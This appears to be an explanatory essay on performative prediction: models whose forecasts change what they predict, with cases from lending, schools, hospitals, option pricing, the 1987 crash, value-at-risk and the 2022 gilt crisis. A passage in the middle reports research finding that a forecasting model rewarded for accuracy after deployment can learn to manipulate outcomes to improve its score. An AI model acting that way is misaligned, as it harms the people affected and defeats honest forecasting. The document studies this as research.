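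The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a lender that predicts default from data on 18,357 people. Borrowers could change three of the model's ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score, and the researchers varied how hard these changes were to make. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A gradual version, which adjusts the parameters by one small step per round, also converged when responses were weak, although none of the simulated cases met the condition that guarantees its convergence. Because the borrowers' responses were simulated, the experiment does not show how strongly real borrowers react.

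The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the lender deploys it. Real borrowers may remember earlier models or take years to adjust. Later researchers have extended the theory to some of these cases.

### From a public forecast to individual predictions

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe three differences between this theory and the older economics. Economists were mainly concerned with a central, public forecast for the whole economy. A lender's model makes a separate prediction about each applicant, which affects the applicant's interest rate and therefore their risk of default. Together, these changes in individual outcomes change the distribution of the data.

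People can also change the features that go into the model, whereas in the older work only the outcome responded. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on people who do this deliberately. A student can look better to an admissions model by moving to a weaker school for a higher class rank or by studying more, but only studying makes the student better prepared. Retraining treats both as shifts in the data. A university would want to discourage only the move, and to do that it needs to know which features cause success and which are only correlated with it.

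Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that the forecaster could predict perfectly in private. In their setting, a correct public forecast has no error, so no other forecast could be more accurate. A machine-learning model may have too few parameters or too little information to predict perfectly. Even a stable model can make large errors, and a different model might make smaller ones once people had responded to that model.

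### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data its own use produces. They use the example of a biased coin to show that this model can differ from the stable one. Their formulas can also be applied to a school, using invented numbers.

Suppose half the pupils had good marks last year and half had poor ones. Without forecasts, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would pass the next exam. A model now forecasts each pupil's chance of passing, and teachers put more effort into pupils with high forecasts. For every ten percentage points a forecast is above 50%, the pupil's chance of passing rises by three points, and for every ten points below 50%, it falls by three. The table shows the results for pupils with good marks. The results for the other group are the mirror image around 50%.

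| Model | Forecast | Pupils who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone saw a forecast | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Repeated retraining raises the forecast from 60% to 63%, then to 63.9%, and on towards 64.3%, where it matches the results. The optimal forecast, 75%, has the lowest average error even though it is 7.5 points too high. This forecast leads teachers to favour the stronger group more, which makes results easier to predict from last year's marks and widens the gap in pass rates between the two groups from 20 points to 35.

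A school can check whether its model is stable by collecting new data, refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. This does not establish that the model is optimal, because data collected under one model do not show what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected under a stable model never give a reason to doubt it.

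The two kinds of model are close together if people respond weakly and the loss is sufficiently bowl-shaped. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the distance between the models is then at most proportional to ε. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the models can otherwise be far apart, and identify conditions under which a developer can search for the optimal model efficiently. But in the school example, the optimal model is also the one that does most to hold back pupils with poor marks.

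### Accuracy through steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces a model's error by finding patterns in the data as they are, from steering, which reduces it by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If the school tested the optimal model on data collected under the stable one, its average error would be 0.241, higher than the stable model's 0.230. The error would fall to 0.225 only after the school deployed the optimal model, and that improvement comes entirely from steering.

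A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy has a reason to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues study this using proper scoring rules, which give an honest forecaster the best expected score provided the forecast has no effect on the outcome. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting a bank run as 1 and no run as 0. In their bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest, because each matches the probability of a run once it is announced, and each has an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to 94.6% and reduces the expected error to 0.054, so the forecaster gets the best score by making a run more likely and slightly overstating its probability.

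"Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules" proves that when forecasts can influence events, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 100% that gets the best expected score is almost never honest. In the paper's simulations, errors larger than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For questions with two possible outcomes, if forecasts have a limited effect on events, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. The paper proves that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

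The training method also affects whether a model learns to manipulate outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to honest forecasts when it converges. Each round treats the existing data as fixed, so it does not reward the model for having influenced them. By contrast, rewarding a model for its accuracy after deployment favours anything that reduces error, including influencing the outcomes, so the model can learn to manipulate them without anyone intending it.

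How far a firm can steer people depends on its reach. Morgenstern had already noted that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this by performative power, the largest average change a firm could cause in people's data through the actions available to it. They illustrate it with internet search, where an online experiment found that consistently moving the top result down could cut its traffic by as much as 66%. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, and we apply that smaller effect to both to be cautious, Google can influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30%, of the site's search traffic.

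A firm with no performative power can only learn its users' behavior rather than steer it. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, competition between just two firms with perfectly interchangeable services reduces each one's power to zero because users can switch freely, though few real services are that easy to swap.

### Well-calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Forecasters often judge their probabilities by calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires this within many groups of people as well as overall.

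The 1954 argument assumed that outcomes respond to forecasts without jumps and that the forecaster knows how people will react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that neither assumption is necessary. The forecaster uses an algorithm designed to stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After n rounds of publishing forecasts and observing results, the forecaster keeps all n forecasting rules the algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds halve it. The proof covers forecasts that affect outcomes but not people's features.

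In the earlier example, an event happens only when its forecast is below 50%. The random forecasts will hover around 50%, and the event will happen about half the time. Someone who noticed that it always follows a forecast of 49% and never one of 51% could predict it much better. The algorithms that Perdomo uses as examples protect against checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, but this check treats 49% and 51% very differently.

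Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can have little value. Suppose, in an extreme case, that investors follow one forecaster's advice so closely when funding start-ups that each start-up's chance of success equals the published probability. If the forecaster publishes 50% for all of them, half succeed and the calibration is perfect. But the forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures, and their average squared error of 0.25 is the largest any forecaster could have in this case. Publishing 0% for some start-ups and 100% for the rest would give no error.

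Perdomo proves a general result that forecasts can pass every calibration check and yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest possible error. If the forecasts were about start-ups, an observer who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and that start-ups were unpredictable.

### Estimating the stable point from samples

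The convergence results above mostly assume that the developer can observe everyone. In practice, each round of retraining uses a sample, and the random error in one round affects the next because the slightly wrong model influences the next set of data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how these errors accumulate and how to calculate a margin of error for the retrained model. The paper argues that this matters because the parameter being estimated is often a policy, such as a tax rate or the minimum credit score for a loan.

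Take the crop example, and suppose the forecaster sets each forecast to the average of n noisy outcomes, each with a variance of σ². After many rounds the variance of the forecast is

σ² / [n × (1 − b²)]

Without feedback, b is 0 and this is the usual formula for an average. When b is −0.5, the margin of error is about 15% wider than the usual formula implies, and when b is 0.9, it is 2.3 times as wide. A developer who ignores feedback will be too confident, most of all when retraining is barely stable.

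The developer therefore has to know how strongly the data respond to the model. Li and colleagues suggest deploying slightly different versions of the model at the same time, for example by varying prices slightly between local markets. The markets must not affect one another, as with the comparisons between cities in the section on structural breaks.

A model may also behave differently where people later use it than where its developer tested it. In the job-centre example, Rodemann and colleagues imagine the German employment agency first trying out its model in Bavaria. The agency retrains the model on the Bavarian results and wants to know how well it will work in the rest of the country, where people will respond to it too.

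Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the agency's expected error. The limits rise with the share of people in the trial whose data changed in response to the predictions, and can also rise quickly with the number of times the agency retrains. In the worst case, the Bavarians behave in ways that confirm the predictions and everyone else behaves in ways that contradict them, so the trial makes the model look far better than it is. If the agency helps more people during the trial, it can therefore be less sure of learning about those it has not yet reached.

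The Bavarian trial is hypothetical, but Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. They took 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. Treating these changes as responses to the predictions, they calculated with 95% confidence that the retrained model's error in the wider population would exceed its error in the sample by at most 0.30. That is a wide margin, since predicting a 50% chance for everybody gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale. The limited size of the sample contributed only 0.01, and the 3% of people whose data had changed contributed the other 0.29.

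This is a worst-case limit, and the actual error may be far lower. The limit is high because Rodemann and colleagues assume very little about how people respond. They advise launching the original model, fitted before anyone had responded, because it has the tightest guarantee. The agency can then use the later Bavarian data to estimate how many people elsewhere will respond. This differs from the advice to retrain until the model is stable, because the agency can retrain only on its trial sample and doesn't know whether people elsewhere will respond the same way.

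### Predicting death in hospital

Doctors sometimes use a model to estimate whether a critically ill patient will die. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use such models as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. If the predicted risk is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and offer only supportive care, and the patient may then die because of that decision. Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge, where a high predicted risk leads to extra care that can prevent the return.

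Retraining can make a wrong prediction permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of patients with a certain brain injury die with treatment and all die without it. Doctors continue treatment when the predicted risk is below 80% and stop when it is higher. At a hospital whose model predicts 70%, doctors treat everyone and 70% die. At another hospital, the model initially predicts 85%, perhaps because it was fitted to a few unlucky cases. Doctors there stop treatment, everyone dies, and retraining raises the prediction to 100%.

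Both models are now stable, and the second has no errors at all. The second hospital's new records include no treated patients, so they cannot be used to show that its model is wrong. Comparing the two hospitals might reveal the problem, but only if their patients were otherwise similar. The records may not be enough to establish that, because doctors who withdraw treatment often know things about a patient that aren't recorded.

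Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more systematic approach, in which the analyst adds the earlier prediction to the patient's features and tests whether that prediction helps explain the outcome. Researchers used this method to evaluate a system that warns schools across Wisconsin about pupils who may drop out. If the warnings lead to effective help, a pupil with a high predicted risk should do better than a similar pupil whose predicted risk is lower.

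The method requires that someone kept the predictions and that similar people received different ones. If the prediction is a smooth function of the recorded features, the analyst cannot separate the prediction's effect from that of the features. Randomly varying the predictions would solve this, but a hospital would struggle to justify doing so when a prediction might end a patient's treatment. The analyst can instead compare patients just above and just below a cut-off, who are similar but may get different care.

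### The option-pricing formula

The best-known claim that a model became true because people used it comes from finance. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at an agreed price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton developed the theory further. An options exchange opened in Chicago that year.

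The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that traders' use of the formula helped move prices towards those it gave. If an option costs 5 dollars and the formula gives 4, traders who trust the formula will sell, and if enough do, the price will fall towards 4. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, call this case the canonical demonstration that a model can shape a market. They also describe MacKenzie's later distinction between using a model, changing behaviour by using it, and making the world more like the model. MacKenzie called the last Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes.

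One objection is that prices might have moved towards the formula because it was right. The formula assumes that traders can buy and sell shares continuously at no cost, which became more realistic when the United States abolished fixed brokerage commissions in 1975 and trading became cheaper. Traders who exploited genuine mispricing would then have pushed prices towards the formula's values. Even if they needed the formula to find the mispricing, this would be a discovery spreading rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy, which starts from a false belief.

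The formula's apparent accuracy also depends on how one tests it. Nobody can observe one of its inputs, the future volatility of the share price, so an analyst can make the formula match almost any single option price by choosing a suitable volatility. A better test is to compare several options on the same share, which should all imply the same volatility.

The Black-Scholes formula's fit to option prices did not last. After the stock market crash of October 1987, options that protect against a large fall became persistently more expensive than the formula implied when the same volatility was assumed for every option, although traders went on using it. If use alone had made the formula true, this should not have happened. A defender of MacKenzie and Millo can answer that they were describing a particular period, and that traders learned from the crash to fear large falls. Settling how much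 of the earlier fit came from the formula's use would require a comparable market whose traders had relied on a different formula.

MacKenzie also recognized that using a model can make it less accurate. The usual example is portfolio insurance, a strategy built on the same theory of option pricing.

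## Value-at-risk and portfolio insurance: how shared risk rules amplified market falls

Portfolio insurance was a way of limiting losses by selling shares as the market fell. American institutions were using it on $60–90 billion of shares when the stock market crashed in October 1987, and some investigators concluded that it had made the crash worse. During the 1990s banks and their regulators adopted another method, value-at-risk, which can also force its users to sell in a falling market. Either method is sensible for one investor in a large market, but when many investors use the same one, their selling can push prices down far enough that they all have to sell again.

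### Copying a put option

A put option on a share index gives its owner the right to sell the index at an agreed price. An investor who owns the index and a put at 100 keeps any gains and cannot end up with less than 100. According to the theory behind the Black-Scholes formula, the investor can get the same result by moving money between shares and cash instead of buying the option.

Suppose the index stands at 100 and moves up or down by 10 points every six months, and cash earns no interest. The investor starts with 105, spends 50 on half a unit of the index and keeps 55 in cash.

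| Index after six months | Trade | Holding for the next six months | Value after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Buy half a unit for 55 | One unit, no cash | 120 or 100 |
| 90 | Sell half a unit for 45 | No units, 100 in cash | 100 |

The investor ends the year with at least 100, and the extra 5 at the start is what the put would have cost. But the plan works only if the investor can sell at 90. If the index drops straight from 100 to 80, the half unit is worth only 40 and the investor is left with 95.

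The finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein helped found the firm that first sold this strategy as portfolio insurance. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an account on stories.finance by someone who worked on the official inquiry, explains that the strategy would cost less than buying puts if the market turned out calmer than option prices implied. The trouble, in this account, was that the firm and its imitators sold it to too many investors.

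In practice most insurers kept their clients' shares and sold index futures, contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. Futures were cheaper to trade, and many insurers had no authority to sell the shares. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, adds that insurers ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches, because constant adjustment was slow and expensive.

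### When selling causes more selling

Suppose a first fall of 1% triggers sales that push the price down by a further κ percent. That second fall triggers more sales, which lower the price by κ × κ percent, and so on. If T is the total fall, everything after the first 1% is κ times T, so

T = 1 + κT, which gives T = 1 / (1 − κ)

The number κ is the loop gain, the further price fall caused by the selling that a first fall of one unit triggers.

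| Loop gain | Total fall after a first fall of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

If the loop gain reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and the price keeps falling until the sellers have nothing left to sell, new buyers arrive or somebody halts trading.

The loop gain depends on three quantities:

κ = a × s × m

Here a is the adoption share, the fraction of all shares held under the rule. Investors who follow the rule sell s percent of their holdings for each 1% fall, and selling 1% of the whole market lowers the price by m percent. If a is 10%, s is 2 and m is 2.5, the loop gain is 0.5. Raising the adoption share to 16% raises the loop gain to 0.8, so the same bad news causes a fall of 5% instead of 2%. An investor who tried the rule when only 1% of the market used it would have found almost no amplification.

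Thin liquidity raises the loop gain, just as wide adoption does. If a shortage of willing buyers raises m from 2.5 to 4, the loop gain again goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Buyers tend to become scarce during a crash, so the loop gain can rise while prices are falling. On the New York Stock Exchange in 1987, dealers called specialists had a duty to keep trading orderly by buying when others wanted to sell. Their combined buying power on the morning of the crash was at most about $3 billion, and each purchase in the falling market reduced it.

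### October 1987

President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) to investigate the crash. It traced the start to two pieces of news on Wednesday 14 October. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than the markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of a congressional committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%.

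A typical portfolio insurance formula required a client to sell more than 20% of its shares after a fall of that size. Portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one of them told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that such sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

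On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and futures on the S&P 500 index fell 29%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold its shares in 13 batches of just under $100 million each. When the insurers pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares, other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York. Even on that day the insurers sold only a small part of what their formulas required.

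The next day provided some evidence about their influence. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in index futures, which shut out most of the insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the closure also removed an alarming signal, because futures prices that morning had implied a Dow of about 1,400 while the index itself was above 1,700.

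Portfolio insurance had also changed behaviour before the crash. The Presidential Task Force found that pension funds had typically put more money into shares during the boom because they expected the insurance to get them out in time. It described an "illusion of liquidity", because the market could absorb a few investors' sales but not everyone's at once. According to Carlson, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week before the crash that critics feared portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout.

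### How much the insurers contributed

The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes the cascade theory, in which portfolio insurers and futures traders set off a downward spiral, as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, thought the insurers had discouraged buyers, who could not tell how much more selling was to come. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange accepted that insurers had sold heavily but regarded them as one group of sellers among many. Staff at the futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), argued that a cascade could explain at most a brief and limited gap between futures and share prices. Share prices also fell steeply in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance.

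Some of the disagreement came from different ways of counting. The task force attributed over 40% of Monday's futures volume to the insurers, but it excluded traders who buy and sell on their own account all day. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which uses the CFTC's data on large traders, attributes 12 to 24% of the selling to insurers. Insurers sold 34,500 of the 162,000 contracts traded on Monday, or 21%, so the two figures are compatible.

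The effect of those sales on the price is much harder to establish. Leland and Rubinstein pointed out in 1988 that portfolio insurers had sold only one in every 500 American shares on 19 October, and doubted that this could lower the market by 20%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, summarise studies of individual companies in which selling 1% of the shares lowers the price by at most 1%. On that basis, the insurers' sales during the whole crash, worth 0.63% of the market, would have lowered prices by at most the same percentage. Prices actually fell 32%, so the loop gain would have been at most about 0.02.

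Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that such studies cannot be applied directly to the whole market. Large trades arrive much more often in index futures than in one company's shares, and they estimate that one day of futures trading corresponds to about 225 days of trading in a typical share. An order for 5% of a day's futures volume is then like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. With this adjustment, they estimate that the insurers' sales lowered prices by about 17%. If so, other causes lowered the market by about 15% and the insurers roughly doubled the fall, which implies a loop gain of about 0.5.

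Their method is rough. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when the actual fall was 25%, and a fall of 0.6% for the brief crash of May 2010, when the actual fall was 5%. Kyle had also worked for the task force, just as Leland and Rubinstein had an interest in defending their product.

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, explain how modest sales could have had a large effect. In their model, investors learn from prices, but when the market falls they cannot be sure whether others are selling because of a formula or because they know something bad. Since the lower price may reflect bad news, it attracts fewer buyers than in standard models, and a relatively small amount of hedging can cause a crash.

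Insurers could reduce the damage by announcing their sales in advance, but only if the announcement attracted more buyers than early sellers. On this reasoning, buyers would come forward because they would know that the sales did not reflect bad news. In October 1987, however, traders who foresaw the insurers' sales sold ahead of them.

### How a value-at-risk limit forces sales

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $1 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Banks also use VaR to limit how much risk their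 traders take.

If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the calculation is simple:

VaR = 2.33 × volatility × value of the holding

Volatility here is the standard deviation of daily returns. A bank with $100 million of shares and a volatility of 1% has a VaR of $2.33 million. Suppose this is also its limit, and that it updates its estimate of volatility with a formula that J.P. Morgan popularised in the 1990s:

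new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

Variance is the square of volatility. If the shares fall 5% in a day, the estimated volatility rises from 1% to 1.56%. The remaining $95 million of shares now has a VaR of $3.46 million, and the bank has to sell $31 million of them to get back within its limit, even if nobody there expects the shares to fall further.

A rise of 5% would have increased the volatility estimate just as much, because the formula squares the return. Hong Kong shares fell more than 15% in one day during the Asian crisis of 1997 and then rebounded by 18%. Daníelsson found that the rebound was the largest cause of the swings in one standard model's VaR that autumn.

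Banks do not always apply their limits so mechanically. VaR estimates can double from one day to the next, and following them strictly would require constant, expensive trading. Daníelsson heard of banks that updated part of the calculation only every three months or smoothed the results. These practices make the forecasts less responsive, but they reduce s in the loop-gain formula.

### Russia and Long-Term Capital Management

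On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world moved money into the safest and most easily traded assets. This hurt Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the economists behind the option-pricing formula. The fund had bet mainly that price gaps between similar securities would narrow, but the gaps widened.

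Long-Term Capital Management started 1998 with nearly $5 billion of capital and about $125 billion of assets, most of which it had bought with borrowed money. A fall of about 4% in the value of the assets would therefore wipe out the capital. By late September the fund had lost most of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together its main creditors and trading partners, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion so that the fund would not have to sell everything at once.

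Daníelsson blames shared risk limits for part of the wider turmoil. By mid-1998, he writes, most financial institutions used similar risk models, estimated from data on several calm years, and regulation gave many of them similar risk limits. When the crisis came, the volatility of some assets rose from 16% to 40% a year. A bank at its limit would have had to sell 60% of its holding of such an asset. Many institutions exceeded their limits at the same time and sold the same kinds of assets, which lowered prices further and drove buyers away.

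This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than for 1987. Daníelsson does not give figures for how much banks sold because of their limits. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the fund's collapse out of their study because nobody had published data on the size of the sales. Banks and funds that had copied the fund's trades would also have wanted to exit them as their losses grew, regardless of their VaR.

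### Poor forecasts and forecasts that change the risk

Daníelsson drew a corollary to Goodhart's law from these episodes: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." In his earlier version, from 2000, the model broke down when used "for its intended purpose", which would include a bank's private use. He supports the claim with two arguments that need different evidence.

One argument is that risk models forecast badly anyway. In Daníelsson's tests of standard models, the number of losses beyond the 99% VaR ranged from 0.37 times the expected number for US government bonds to 2.18 times for Hong Kong shares. Over about 2,500 daily forecasts, that is roughly 9 and 55 large losses instead of the expected 25.

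Errors of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. But Daníelsson's standard for an acceptable model, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, is strict for such a rare event. Even a perfect model would fall outside that range about a quarter of the time if the large losses occurred independently. He also calculated the forecasts after the fact, so they cannot have influenced the prices he tested them on. The poor ratios are evidence about the quality of the models, but they do not show that using the models changes risk.

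He also argues that forecasts which were accurate in calm times fail because people act on them. A model estimated when some traders buy while others sell describes a market in which their trades largely cancel out. If a shock then makes them all sell under the same rule, prices move differently from anything in the data. Better statistics would not help much, because data from calm years contain little information about what happens when everyone sells together.

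Traders can also undermine a risk model without moving any price. Suppose two bonds are equally risky, but the model puts one bond's risk at half its true level. A trader with a VaR limit can hold twice as much of that bond, and will prefer it if it pays even slightly more. The bank's money therefore moves towards the assets whose risk the model most underestimates, an effect that a column on the economics website VoxEU calls error maximisation. The column's example is complex mortgage-related securities before 2008, which had the highest credit rating but paid more than ordinary bonds with the same rating. As more investors use the same model, more of them take on the same underestimated risks.

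### Amplification with correct forecasts

Risk limits can amplify a market fall even if nobody's forecast is wrong. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) study what they call endogenous risk, which market participants create or enlarge by reacting to one another and to their risk models. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed more and more because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its movement and so fell into step.

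In their model, financial institutions maximize expected profit regardless of risk, but their VaR may not exceed their capital. They trade with other investors who buy more when prices are low. Everyone has rational expectations, so the volatility that people expect is the volatility that occurs. An institution can hold assets worth at most its capital divided by its VaR per dollar of assets. A price fall therefore lowers this limit both by reducing the institution's capital and by raising volatility, which increases VaR per dollar of assets.

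Without the institutions, volatility in the model would be 40% a year. The table shows the formula's results for the parameter values that Danielsson and colleagues use for their charts.

| Institutions' total capital (model units) | Volatility |
|---|---|
| 19 | 13% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 4 | 59% |
| Close to 0 | 40% |

Institutions with plenty of capital buy when prices fall, which steadies the market. As they lose capital, they have to sell when prices fall, and volatility rises above what it would be without them. If they lose nearly all their capital, they are too small to affect prices much. Forced selling also makes prices of unrelated assets fall together, because an institution that loses money on one asset has to sell others.

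The traders' volatility forecasts in this model already account for the effect of their own trading on the market, like the stable points in performative prediction. More accurate forecasting would therefore not stop the amplification. This differs from Daníelsson's corollary because the risk model here keeps working while its use makes the market more dangerous. The model also suggests why a shared rule can look harmless for years. While capital is plentiful, the rule's users make markets calmer, and the low volatility lets them borrow more.

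Other theoretical work agrees only in part. In simulations by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, VaR limits lowered average prices and raised volatility, most of all in crises. Peffer (2004) also found less stable prices in a simulated market where VaR limits were widespread. But according to *What happens when you regulate risk* (Zigrand and Danielsson, 2001), risk limits make one kind of systemic crisis less likely, while making market falls bigger and reducing liquidity. In *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006) modelled banks that anticipate future limits when deciding what to hold, and found that VaR limits could raise or lower share-price volatility.

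### Evidence from banks' trading results

If VaR limits made banks behave alike, their profits and losses should move together. In 2002 the economist Philippe Jorion studied the trading revenues of large American banks and found only weak correlations between them. He also argued that the official capital requirement changes too slowly to cause a sudden wave of selling, because it normally depends on a bank's average VaR over the past 60 trading days. In the example above, raising VaR from $2.33 million to $3.46 million for one day increases the 60-day average by less than 1%.

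In another study published in 2002, Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien compared the daily results of six large American banks with the banks' own VaR forecasts. The forecasts were generally cautious, and at most of the banks losses exceeded them on fewer than one day in a hundred. Losses exceeded the forecasts mainly between August and October 1998, sometimes by a large amount. A simple statistical model of each bank's past profits and losses forecast its risk about as well as the bank's far more detailed system.

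These results are evidence against the idea that VaR had made the banks behave identically, but they are weaker evidence about crises. Several days of identical selling may not show up in quarterly revenues, which also include customer fees that can rise when markets are busy. The 60-day average applies to the capital requirement, not to traders' internal limits, which a bank may enforce every day. The large losses that Berkowitz and O'Brien observed also came close together, during the crisis that Daníelsson describes.

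Firms would reduce risk after a shock even without VaR, as Daníelsson accepts. He also notes that regulation played no direct part in the portfolio insurers' selling in 1987, and he conceded in 2000 that banks build their own risk models and so do not all trade alike. The effect of a VaR rule is therefore only the extra selling it causes, or the extent to which it makes firms sell at more similar times. Measuring that effect would require comparable banks without the rule, trading in a market unaffected by the other banks' sales.

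### What regulators changed

The 1987 task force recommended circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far, and Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* counts them among the reforms that followed. American share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. A pause gives buyers time to find out what is happening and raise money, but it doesn't reduce how much investors following a formula must sell once trading resumes.

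The prospect of a trading halt can also make traders sell sooner. Early in the afternoon on 19 October 1987, news spread that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission was willing to discuss a temporary halt. Carlson reports that this prompted more selling by traders who feared being unable to get out. Fixed thresholds for halting trading prevent that kind of rumour, but traders can still rush to sell as the market approaches a threshold.

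After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee required banks to calculate a second VaR using data from a period of severe stress. This makes capital requirements depend less on how calm the past year has been, so banks need more capital in good times and the requirement rises less in a crisis. The committee later decided to replace VaR in the capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases. Banks also have to calibrate expected shortfall to a stressed period.

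Expected shortfall corrects a weakness of VaR, which ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. A VaR of $1 million is compatible with a worst loss of $1.1 million or $100 million, and a bank can reduce its VaR by taking on a small chance of an enormous loss. The new standard averages the losses in the worst 2.5% of cases. If returns are normally distributed, the result is almost the same as a 99% VaR, and it is higher if extreme losses are more common. But a year of trading contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%, so their average loss is hard to estimate. Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures* quotes research by Jón Daníelsson and Chen Zhou, who found that expected shortfall is less accurate than VaR. They also calculated that estimates of either measure need half a century of daily data to become as reliable as they should be in theory.

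Neither change prevents banks from selling together. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand recommend that banks build up extra capital in booms and use it in downturns. Capital that a bank may never use doesn't help in a crisis, which they illustrate with Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the station at all times. Danielsson and his co-authors add that even with usable buffers, traders' internal VaR limits and lenders' demands for more collateral would cause selling when risk rises.

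### British pension funds in 2022

Many institutions outside banking can set off such a loop. British pension schemes owe payments decades ahead, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, many schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more long-term gilts (British government bonds) than the schemes could otherwise afford. When interest rates rise, gilts lose value and the lenders ask for more collateral.

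Suppose a fund has £25 million of its own money and borrows £75 million to hold £100 million of gilts. If gilts fall by 1%, its own money drops to £24 million. To get back to holding gilts worth four times its own money, it has to sell £3 million of them. So s in the loop-gain formula is about 3, higher than for a typical portfolio insurer in 1987. In practice LDI funds kept spare collateral and could ask the pension schemes for cash, but in September 2022 gilt prices fell too fast for many schemes to provide it in time.

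The fall accelerated after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the yield on 30-year gilts rose more than twice as much in four days as in any other four-day period since 2000. Without intervention, he said, the market might have faced at least £50 billion of sales in a short time, compared with recent average trading in long-term gilts of about £12 billion a day. The Bank started buying gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion worth by 14 October.

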